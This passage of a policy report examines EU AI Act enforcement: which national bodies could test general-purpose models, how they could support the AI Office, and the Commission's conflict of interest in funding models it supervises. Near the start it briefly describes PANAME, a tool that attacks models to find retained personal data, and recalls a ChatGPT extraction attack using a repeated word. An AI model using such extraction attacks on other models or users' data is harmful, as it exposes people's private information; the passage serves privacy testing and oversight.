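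The same day, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN released PANAME with the French data protection authority, CNIL, which is not a member of INESIA. This free, open-source library attacks a model to find out whether it has retained personal data. In *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, Lausson (2026) recalls an earlier attack in which asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was enough to make it disclose data.

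PANAME would fill a gap in the Apertus team's memorisation tests, which used only long passages from books. The results would also be easier to verify than those from a closed model. If Apertus produced someone's address, a tester could search the model's published training data to see whether the address was there or it had been made up.

For 2027, INESIA plans to strengthen its evaluation methods, develop French expertise in adversarial testing, follow the diagnosis of AI incidents, and work more closely with other French evaluators and with AI safety institutes abroad. ANSSI gives no staff numbers or deadlines for these plans and does not list a public language model for testing.

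### What INESIA can do with a model

INESIA can download an open-weight model such as EuroLLM-22B, test it and publish the results without anyone's permission. It can also send worrying results to the AI Office or to a member of the Scientific Panel, who could propose a qualified alert. It cannot demand unpublished code, order the developer to fix the model, impose a fine or stop a release.

The limits on INESIA's access matter most before a model is released. If EUROPA's developers kept the weights private while they tested the model, INESIA would need an invitation from them to evaluate it. Without one, the AI Office could obtain access under Article 92 of the AI Act and appoint some of INESIA's engineers as independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf.

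INESIA's members may have a larger role in supervising AI systems. France's 2025 plan for enforcing the AI Act gave supervisory powers to existing regulators, with technical support from ANSSI and PEReN. CNIL can also investigate a model under data protection law, which applies separately from the Act. PANAME could help CNIL decide whether a model contains personal data.

INESIA does not appear to have published any test of Apertus, EuroLLM, ALIA or another public language model. Its members have tested at least one privately developed French model, Mistral Large, in the joint multilingual exercise, but that exercise covered the model's safeguards rather than its dangerous abilities.

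A security service has an obvious reason to start with the American and Chinese models that attackers are more likely to use. Public models would be convenient to test next because their weights are free and their developers are mostly universities that would probably welcome help. The cyber tests already exist, and running them on Apertus 1.5 and Prelude would take much less work than designing them did.

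### Spain, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands

Spain created AESIA in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. Unlike INESIA, it is an agency with its own legal personality, and its main job is supervision. If BSC is right that AESIA verifies the ALIA models, it is the only national body reported to have checked one of the main public models, but outsiders cannot tell whether it tested ALIA for dangerous abilities or only read its documentation.

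Germany's government approved a bill in February 2026 that made the Federal Network Agency the main authority for the Act. The agency regulates telecoms, energy and other networks, so it knows how to supervise companies, but the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has deeper expertise in attacks on AI. The BSI has already worked with ANSSI, for example on joint recommendations about AI programming assistants in 2024.

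In September 2025, Italy passed a law that made the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) responsible for supervising AI systems and the Agency for Digital Italy responsible for overseeing the bodies that certify them. ACN has a centre that tests technology bought for critical infrastructure. That experience would help it check the security of a model's servers and run cyberattack tests, but would help much less with testing for manipulation.

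The Netherlands planned to divide supervision among several regulators, coordinated by its data protection authority and its digital infrastructure authority. Before the October 2025 election, the data protection authority asked four chatbots, including Mistral's Le Chat, for voting advice. It found that they put one of the same two parties first in more than half of cases, whatever the user's views. The authority needed no special powers to do this, because it used the chatbots as an ordinary user would. It worked in Dutch and knew the Dutch parties, and tests for harmful manipulation need this kind of local expertise.

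| Country | Main bodies | Role under the AI Act | Most relevant testing experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | INESIA | Technical support; no supervisory power | Cyberattacks, sensitive knowledge, language and image systems |
| Spain | AESIA | Supervises AI systems | Reported checks of ALIA, with no published method |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency; BSI | The Agency supervises AI systems under the 2026 bill | Cybersecurity, at the BSI |
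| Italy | ACN; Agency for Digital Italy | ACN supervises AI systems | Technology for critical infrastructure, at ACN |
| Netherlands | Data protection authority; digital infrastructure authority | Coordinate several supervisors under the Dutch plan | Political bias in chatbots |

It is unclear how many people at any of these bodies could evaluate a general-purpose model. The Act required each member state to report to the Commission on whether its authorities had enough money and staff, first by August 2025 and then every two years. Publishing those reports would show the AI Office and others where to look for testers.

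### Late appointments

Only eight of the 27 member states had named their contact points by March 2026. Some of the delay is understandable, since governments generally need a national law to give an authority new powers, and Germany and the Netherlands both held elections in 2025.

The delay makes it harder for the AI Office to borrow staff, though it does not affect the Office's own powers. An authority that does not yet officially exist can't recruit AI specialists, and once established, it is unlikely to lend any in its first year. A country without a contact point may still have testers working at a university or a cybersecurity agency that has no formal role under the Act.

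### How national expertise could reach the AI Office

#### Contracts

LNE is already part of the Capgemini consortium that will run cyber tests for the Office. A contract gives the Office a defined service and lets it keep the tests confidential. But this one buys little of LNE's time. At €150,000 per specialist per year, its €2 million would pay for about 13 person-years. If the contract lasted three years and the three known partners shared the money equally, LNE could assign one or two people to the work.

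Contracts also take a long time to award, and they suit security agencies such as ANSSI less well than laboratories that sell their services. LNE offers services to companies preparing for the AI Act, so the Office would have to make sure that LNE did not evaluate its customers' models.

Article 84 of the Act offers a more permanent arrangement. It requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to give independent technical advice to the Commission and national authorities. LNE looks like a natural candidate. If it were designated, the Office could ask for its advice without running a new competition for each question, although the work would still need funding.

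#### Secondments

A national official can work at the Commission for a few years while their home employer keeps paying their salary. This avoids some of the Office's recruitment problems, because an ANSSI engineer would not have to accept a Commission contract or compete for a permanent post.

If five countries each seconded two specialists to work full-time on evaluations, the Office's estimated capacity would rise from 12 full-time evaluators to 22, and from 11 evaluations a year to about 20. That would be almost enough to keep up with 21 new models a year.

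The main reason not to expect those ten people soon is that their countries would have to do without them. ANSSI needs its best engineers to protect French hospitals and ministries, particularly after a year of break-ins by AI agents. The Commission could make the offer more attractive by paying for replacements and letting secondees bring home the methods they learn. Despite the likely delay, secondments seem the fastest way to strengthen the Office before the first public model crosses the threshold.

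#### Joint tests

In a joint test, each body keeps its own staff and runs part of a shared evaluation. This works particularly well for languages, because national bodies could find the native speakers for a safety test in all 24 official languages more easily than the Office could. France was the only EU country with its own seat among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, so the Office would have to organise a separate exercise to include Latvia or Malta.

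The results would help the Office decide what to investigate, but they might not be enough to justify an order to a developer. The Office would have to know exactly which version of the model each country had tested, how the graders worked and whether any of them had a conflict of interest. It could repeat the most important tests itself, or appoint the testers under Article 92 before testing began.

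*AI and Cybersecurity*, by CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, proposes a broader European public-private network for evaluating models, built around INESIA and leading European AI laboratories. Companies could contribute expertise and computing power that public bodies lack. But they could also shape the tests for their own models, so the network would need to let them suggest test methods without giving them the final questions or a say in the results.

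### When a state builds a model and lends the testers

A government that has paid for a model will want it to succeed, and its testers may know this even if nobody pressures them. In Spain, AESIA belongs to the digital ministry, which also promotes ALIA. In France, the DGE helps steer INESIA and also supports the French AI industry. France is one of the seven countries behind EFAI, the new research laboratory, so INESIA could one day have to evaluate a model that the French government helped fund.

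The overlap between developing and evaluating models is already closer in the Netherlands. TNO, a public research organisation, leads the development of GPT-NL, a language model funded by the Dutch government. It is also a partner in the AI Office's contract on sociotechnical risks. GPT-NL is so small that it is unlikely to pose systemic risk, but TNO should still not evaluate it for the Office or help evaluate a direct competitor.

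A rule barring national testers from evaluating models their own government has funded would work for ALIA, which French engineers could test with help from Spanish speakers. It would work badly for EFAI, because France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands are all founders. The rule would exclude INESIA, the BSI, ACN and the Dutch authorities, so only AESIA, of the bodies compared here, could take part. It would also exclude people with no connection to the project, such as an LNE engineer who has never worked with the laboratory.

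The AI Office would do better to exclude institutions and people with a direct interest. It could bar any body that helped build the model, ask each tester about recent jobs and grants, and choose a lead evaluator from a country that had not funded the project. Publishing the method and as many results as safety allows would let others notice if the testers had been lenient.

Secrecy is a harder problem for INESIA than for a university. If ANSSI discovered that a model could disable a power station, it might want to tell the operator and keep the details from almost everyone else. National security remains the responsibility of member states, so France could decline to share those details. But the AI Office would need enough evidence to justify restricting the model, and the developer would need enough to respond to the finding. France and the Office should agree how to handle such a finding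 before they test a model together.

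## The European Commission as both funder and supervisor

The European Commission has the same conflict of interest as national testers. It pays for several public language models, helps run the supercomputers they are trained on, and has released its own model. It is also the only body that can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The conflict is greatest over the Commission's own model, because no outside body clearly has the power to enforce those rules against the Commission.

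### Where the EU's money and computing time go

OpenEuroLLM has a €20.65 million grant from the Digital Europe Programme, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*. heise online's *Language model* puts the project's total budget at €37.4 million, so the EU pays about 55% of it. The Commission also gave the project its STEP label, which is meant to strengthen European industry by supporting critical technologies. It was the first Digital Europe project to receive the label, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission awards STEP label to multilingual artificial intelligence project for Europe* (2025).

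Computing time comes from EuroHPC, which the Commission governs together with the participating states. OpenEuroLLM describes itself as the first AI project with "strategic access" to several EuroHPC centres. It has computing hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, and the centres that run these four machines are all consortium partners. If the AI Office wanted to check the consortium's compute figures against the centres' records, it would get those records from the developer's own partners.

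EuroLLM received EU research money through UTTER, a Horizon Europe project on speech and translation. UTTER also paid for other research, so its budget would overstate what the EU spent on the model. Spain financed ALIA partly from NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The Commission has less influence over that spending, because it assesses a country's recovery plan as a whole and the government chooses the projects.

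| Model | EU money | EuroHPC computing time | Who chose the project for funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | €20.65 million | Over 10 million GPU-hours | Commission |
| EuroLLM | Part of UTTER's budget; European Research Council | 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, plus earlier grants | EU research programmes |
| ALIA | Part of Spain's recovery money | Time on MareNostrum 5 | Spanish government |
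| EU Institutional LLM | Commission's own staff and budget | 50,000 node-hours on Leonardo, or about 200,000 GPU-hours | Commission |

### How this compares with the evaluation budget

The AI Office's six evaluation contracts are worth €9.08 million and are funded by the same Digital Europe Programme. OpenEuroLLM's grant alone is 2.3 times as large. If a GPU-hour is worth between €1 and €2, the 12.2 million hours in the table add between €12 million and €24 million. The EU's identifiable support for these models would then be 3.6 to 5 times the value of the evaluation contracts.

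This leaves out the research money for EuroLLM and the recovery money for ALIA. It also leaves out LLMs4EU, a separate Digital Europe project with a contract worth about €40 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Large Language Models for the European Union* (2025).

The ratio does not measure bias or neglect, because training a model costs far more than testing one. The evaluation contracts are also mainly for studying the leading companies' models, and they exclude the salaries of the AI Office's own evaluators.

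At €150,000 a year for a specialist, the 48 person-weeks assumed earlier for a full evaluation would add about €164,000, or 0.8%, to the cost of OpenEuroLLM's grant. The short check of six person-weeks would add about €20,000, or 0.1%. The Commission could easily afford to have every model it funds tested, if it could find people to do the testing.

### Promotion and enforcement in the same department

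The AI Office belongs to DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department. The department enforces the EU's rules on AI and wants Europe to lead the world in AI innovation, according to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. The AI Office also both enforces the rules and promotes innovation. The table combines the list of units in the European Commission's *European AI Office* with descriptions from EUbusiness.

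| Unit | Main work | Role |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety | Identifies systemic risks and ways to test for them | Enforcement |
| Regulation and Compliance | Applies the AI Act | Enforcement |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funds research; coordinates GenAI4EU, which encourages the development of new models | Promotion |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Oversees the EU's AI strategy, encourages companies to use AI and helps set up AI Factories | Promotion |
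| AI for Societal Good | Works with other countries on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Promotion |
| AI in Health and Life Science | Probably promotes AI in medicine and biology, judging by its name | Promotion |

An evaluator in the safety unit therefore doesn't normally decide who gets a grant. But both sides of the office report to the same director and the same head of department. Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, is at the top. She speaks for the Commission when it sends OpenAI a request for information, and her job is also to make Europe less dependent on companies like OpenAI.

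### The Commission's own language model

The EU Institutional LLM, released on 16 July 2026, comes from the Commission's translation department, DG Translation. The department's presentation *Empowering Europe with Language Data for European AI* (Ellinides, 2026) lists "setting an example for the public sector" among the project's aims.

The engineers further trained Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B on Euramis, the EU institutions' translation database. Euramis holds over 100 billion tokens, according to the EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale*. Each of the smaller languages has at least a billion, about 1% of the total. By comparison, the European Commission puts Maltese at 0.03% of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages used to train many models.

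A model trained on new languages tends to lose some of what it knew before. The team planned to counter this with replay, mixing older kinds of text into the new training data. DG Translation reports that the new model beat the original Mixtral in every language tested, on a benchmark made from EU institutional texts. This is encouraging, but the benchmark favours the new model because it resembles the training data.

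EuroHPC JU describes the Euramis data as safe in terms of copyright and free of disinformation. That description applies only to the data the Commission added. Further training does not erase what Mixtral learned from its original data, which Mistral has not published. The department built the model partly because other developers reveal too little about their training data, but starting from Mixtral left it with some of the same problem.

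The department has also started writing tests for other people's models. Slator reports that EU MMLU contains more than 1,000 knowledge questions, initially in 16 EU languages. Professional and student translators translated them without starting from machine translation. The department hopes to establish a standard for multilingual AI evaluation in Europe. Such tests need careful human translation, but a department that publishes a model should not have final control over the benchmark used to rank it.

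#### Is the Commission the legal provider?

According to the transparency chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice (2025), a public authority can become the provider of a model it modifies. This depends mainly on whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Mistral has not said how many tokens it used to train Mixtral, a figure needed to calculate that compute. If the Commission cannot estimate the compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^23 FLOP.

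Mixtral uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token. One pass through Euramis would take:

6 × 13 billion × 100 billion ≈ 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP

This is less than a quarter of the fallback limit. To reach the limit, the team would have had to train on about 430 billion tokens, or more than four passes through the database. At the 80% utilisation the team reports for its software, that would have taken less than a fifth of its hours on Leonardo. But the true limit is probably higher than the fallback, because Mixtral would pass 10^23 FLOP after 1.3 trillion tokens of training, and many models of its generation were trained on more.

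The Commission is therefore probably not the provider, though DG Translation could settle the question by publishing the number of tokens it used. The Commission could also argue that giving a model away as a public service is not a commercial activity. That argument is stronger for the Commission than for a consortium that includes companies.

If the Commission were the provider, it would have needed a copyright policy from the day of release, along with a summary of the data it added. It would probably also need technical documentation, because limiting access to legal entities based in the EU seems to rule out the open-source exemption.

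#### Who could enforce the rules against it?

The AI Office would decide whether DG Translation was a provider, using guidelines that the Commission wrote. If DG Translation was a provider, the Office would be supervising another part of the Commission. It would also be supervising a project in which its own department, DG CNECT, has a stake as DG Translation's partner in developing AI-based language services.

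Formal enforcement would make little sense because Commission departments are not separate legal persons. The Commission would be sending a binding order to itself and paying any fine out of the EU budget. In practice, the AI Office could only write to its colleagues and ask them to fix the problem.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which is independent of the Commission, supervises eSummary, the document-summary service that runs on this model. The EDPS can demand documents, make unannounced inspections and order the withdrawal of a system, according to its *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026). It can also fine EU institutions under certain conditions.

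Those EDPS powers apply to AI systems. The EDPS could order the Commission to stop using eSummary, but it probably could not make it publish a training summary or stop others from downloading the model. One article of the AI Act names the EDPS as the competent authority wherever EU institutions fall within the law, which might support a broader reading. Article 88 supports a narrower one, because it gives the Commission exclusive power over the rules for models.

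The EDPS has tried to keep the AI Office from supervising the EU institutions' AI systems. In January 2026, when the Digital Omnibus was still a draft, it issued *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* with the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national data protection authorities. The draft excluded the institutions' systems from the AI Office's new powers only in its preamble. The two bodies asked for the article on those powers to state the exclusion expressly, partly to ensure that the systems' supervisor was independent. The final article does not list EU institutions among its exceptions.

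The European Parliament has also published a model, EuroLLM-22B-EU-legislative, which appears from its name to be a version of EuroLLM-22B adapted to EU laws. This adaptation is unlikely to have used enough compute to make the Parliament a provider. If it did, the Commission would be supervising the Parliament, which is responsible for holding the Commission to account.

### How the conflict could affect decisions

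The AI Office has too few evaluators to test every model, so it must choose which to test first. Leaving a public model until last is sensible if the model is well behind the leading ones, but it also suits a department that would prefer not to find problems in a project it paid for. Outsiders cannot tell which reason led to the delay unless the Office publishes how it sets priorities.

As a funder, the Commission learns about delays, changes to the training data and plans for larger models, which a supervisor would otherwise have to ask about. An official who saw that a planned training run would cross the systemic-risk threshold, for example, could remind the consortium to notify the AI Office. But a consortium that hopes for another grant may not want its funder to hear about a bad test result. Officials who already know a project well may also settle for a friendly conversation when they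 would send a private company a formal request.

Restricting a model would be hardest for the Commission. When it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, it promised a model "designed to outperform state-of-the-art systems" (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026). If EUROPA's model turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to restrict a model that it had advertised to public authorities across Europe, after choosing the project over the other applicants. OpenEuroLLM's website carries a disclaimer that its contents are the consortium's sole responsibility and not necessarily the EU's opinion, but a similar disclaimer would not spare the officials who picked EUROPA much embarrassment.

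The AI Office could also treat a public developer harshly to prove its independence. Even if every official behaved properly, the conflict of interest could still do damage. An American company facing a fine could ask why an EU-funded model with similar faults had received only a letter, and the Commission would have to show that it had applied the same standard to both.

#### What would count as evidence of bias

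The risk of favouritism comes from how the Commission is organised, and none of this is evidence that officials have favoured anyone. They have had few opportunities to do so, because the AI Office could not enforce the rules until August 2026 and none of the EU-funded models is known to have systemic risk. The "particular consideration" promised to newcomers helps private start-ups as much as public developers.

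Detecting bias would require comparing similar cases. Some of the companies that the Commission questioned about copyright in August 2026 had not published a training summary. If an EU-funded developer had also not published one but received no letter, that would be cause for concern, though a single case could be an oversight. The Commission could allow this comparison by publishing the full list of recipients once the cases are closed.

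### The existing safeguards

The separate units inside the AI Office are a safeguard in everyday work. They are less useful for major decisions, because the Commission, not the safety unit, formally decides on a fine or a recall.

A provider that considers a fine too harsh can challenge it at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The courts offer much less protection when the Commission is too lenient, because a competitor or citizen usually cannot force it to open a case.

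The European Ombudsman can investigate whether the Commission was lenient toward a model it funded, and can inspect the Commission's files. Anyone living in the EU can complain to the Ombudsman about maladministration, including conflicts of interest. The Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding, but the Commission would find it awkward to ignore a public finding that it had protected its own project. The European Court of Auditors can examine whether the Commission spent a grant properly and enforced its conditions. Neither body tests language models, and the Court's reports often appear years after the spending.

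The AI Act sets stricter independence rules for private assessors than for the AI Office. Bodies that certify high-risk systems must be independent of the provider and the operator (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Code of Practice likewise calls for external evaluators to have no financial ties to the provider, a standard that an organisation would struggle to meet if it had given the developer €20 million.

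### Using the grants to require tests

The Commission's double role has one advantage. As a funder, it can use the grant agreement to require tests for large-scale harm, whatever the model's size. Under the AI Act, the AI Office cannot require these tests for a model below the systemic-risk threshold unless it first designates the model as posing systemic risk.

Payment should depend on running the tests and publishing the results, not on passing, because a developer paid for passing would have a reason to choose easy tests. An external evaluator should run the tests and send its report to the AI safety unit and the funding unit at the same time, so that neither the developer nor the funder could withhold poor results.

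The Commission could ask for a short check of each new OpenEuroLLM assistant model and pay for it separately, since the original budget may not include money for testing. This seems the best remedy available now because it needs no new law and would produce evidence about the models whether or not the Commission's officials are biased.

### Separating promotion from supervision

EU nuclear law deals with the same problem directly. Since 2009, member states have had to keep the nuclear safety regulator functionally separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. After the Fukushima accident, the EU strengthened the rule, requiring among other things that the regulator have its own budget and enough qualified staff. Today's public language models are far less dangerous than a reactor, but the reason for the rule applies to AI as well, since an official who is responsible for an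 industry's success will find it harder to shut part of it down.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also has a dual role. It has to certify some of the EU institutions' high-risk AI systems before use and supervise them afterwards. It acknowledges that this creates a possible conflict of interest, and plans separate procedures and, where necessary, separate staff for the two jobs.

The AI Office could apply the same principle to its grants by publishing a rule that bars anyone who selected or monitored a project from supervising it. The Commission could go further and move the units that fund and promote AI to another department. It set up the AI Office by its own decision in 2024, so it could probably reorganise the office the same way. The commissioners would still oversee both funding and supervision, but the head of the AI Office would no longer be responsible for both.

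Lawmakers could let the EDPS enforce the rules on models against EU institutions, which would cover the Commission's own models. The EDPS would need more staff. It already expects to supervise hundreds of AI systems across about 80 institutions, and it names finding enough staff and money as one of its main challenges. Since the institutions have published only a couple of models so far, the EDPS could hire outside evaluators for each one.

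The most ambitious option is an independent AI agency. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to make the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but the final law left it inside the Commission. Later criticism from Axel Voss and the think tank Pour Demain has focused on the Office's staff and budget.

An agency would have a clearer duty to supervise and would not have to defend grants it had made. However, creating one would take years of legislation, and the first public models would probably cross the threshold in the meantime. The agency would also have to recruit from the same small pool of evaluators. EU case law limits how much discretion lawmakers can give an agency, so the Commission might keep the final decision on fines and recalls. Member states usually sit on the boards of EU agencies, and several of them are also paying for language models. Spain would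 have a seat when the agency discussed ALIA, and seven governments would have seats when it discussed EFAI, so the agency would need rules to keep funders out of decisions about their models.
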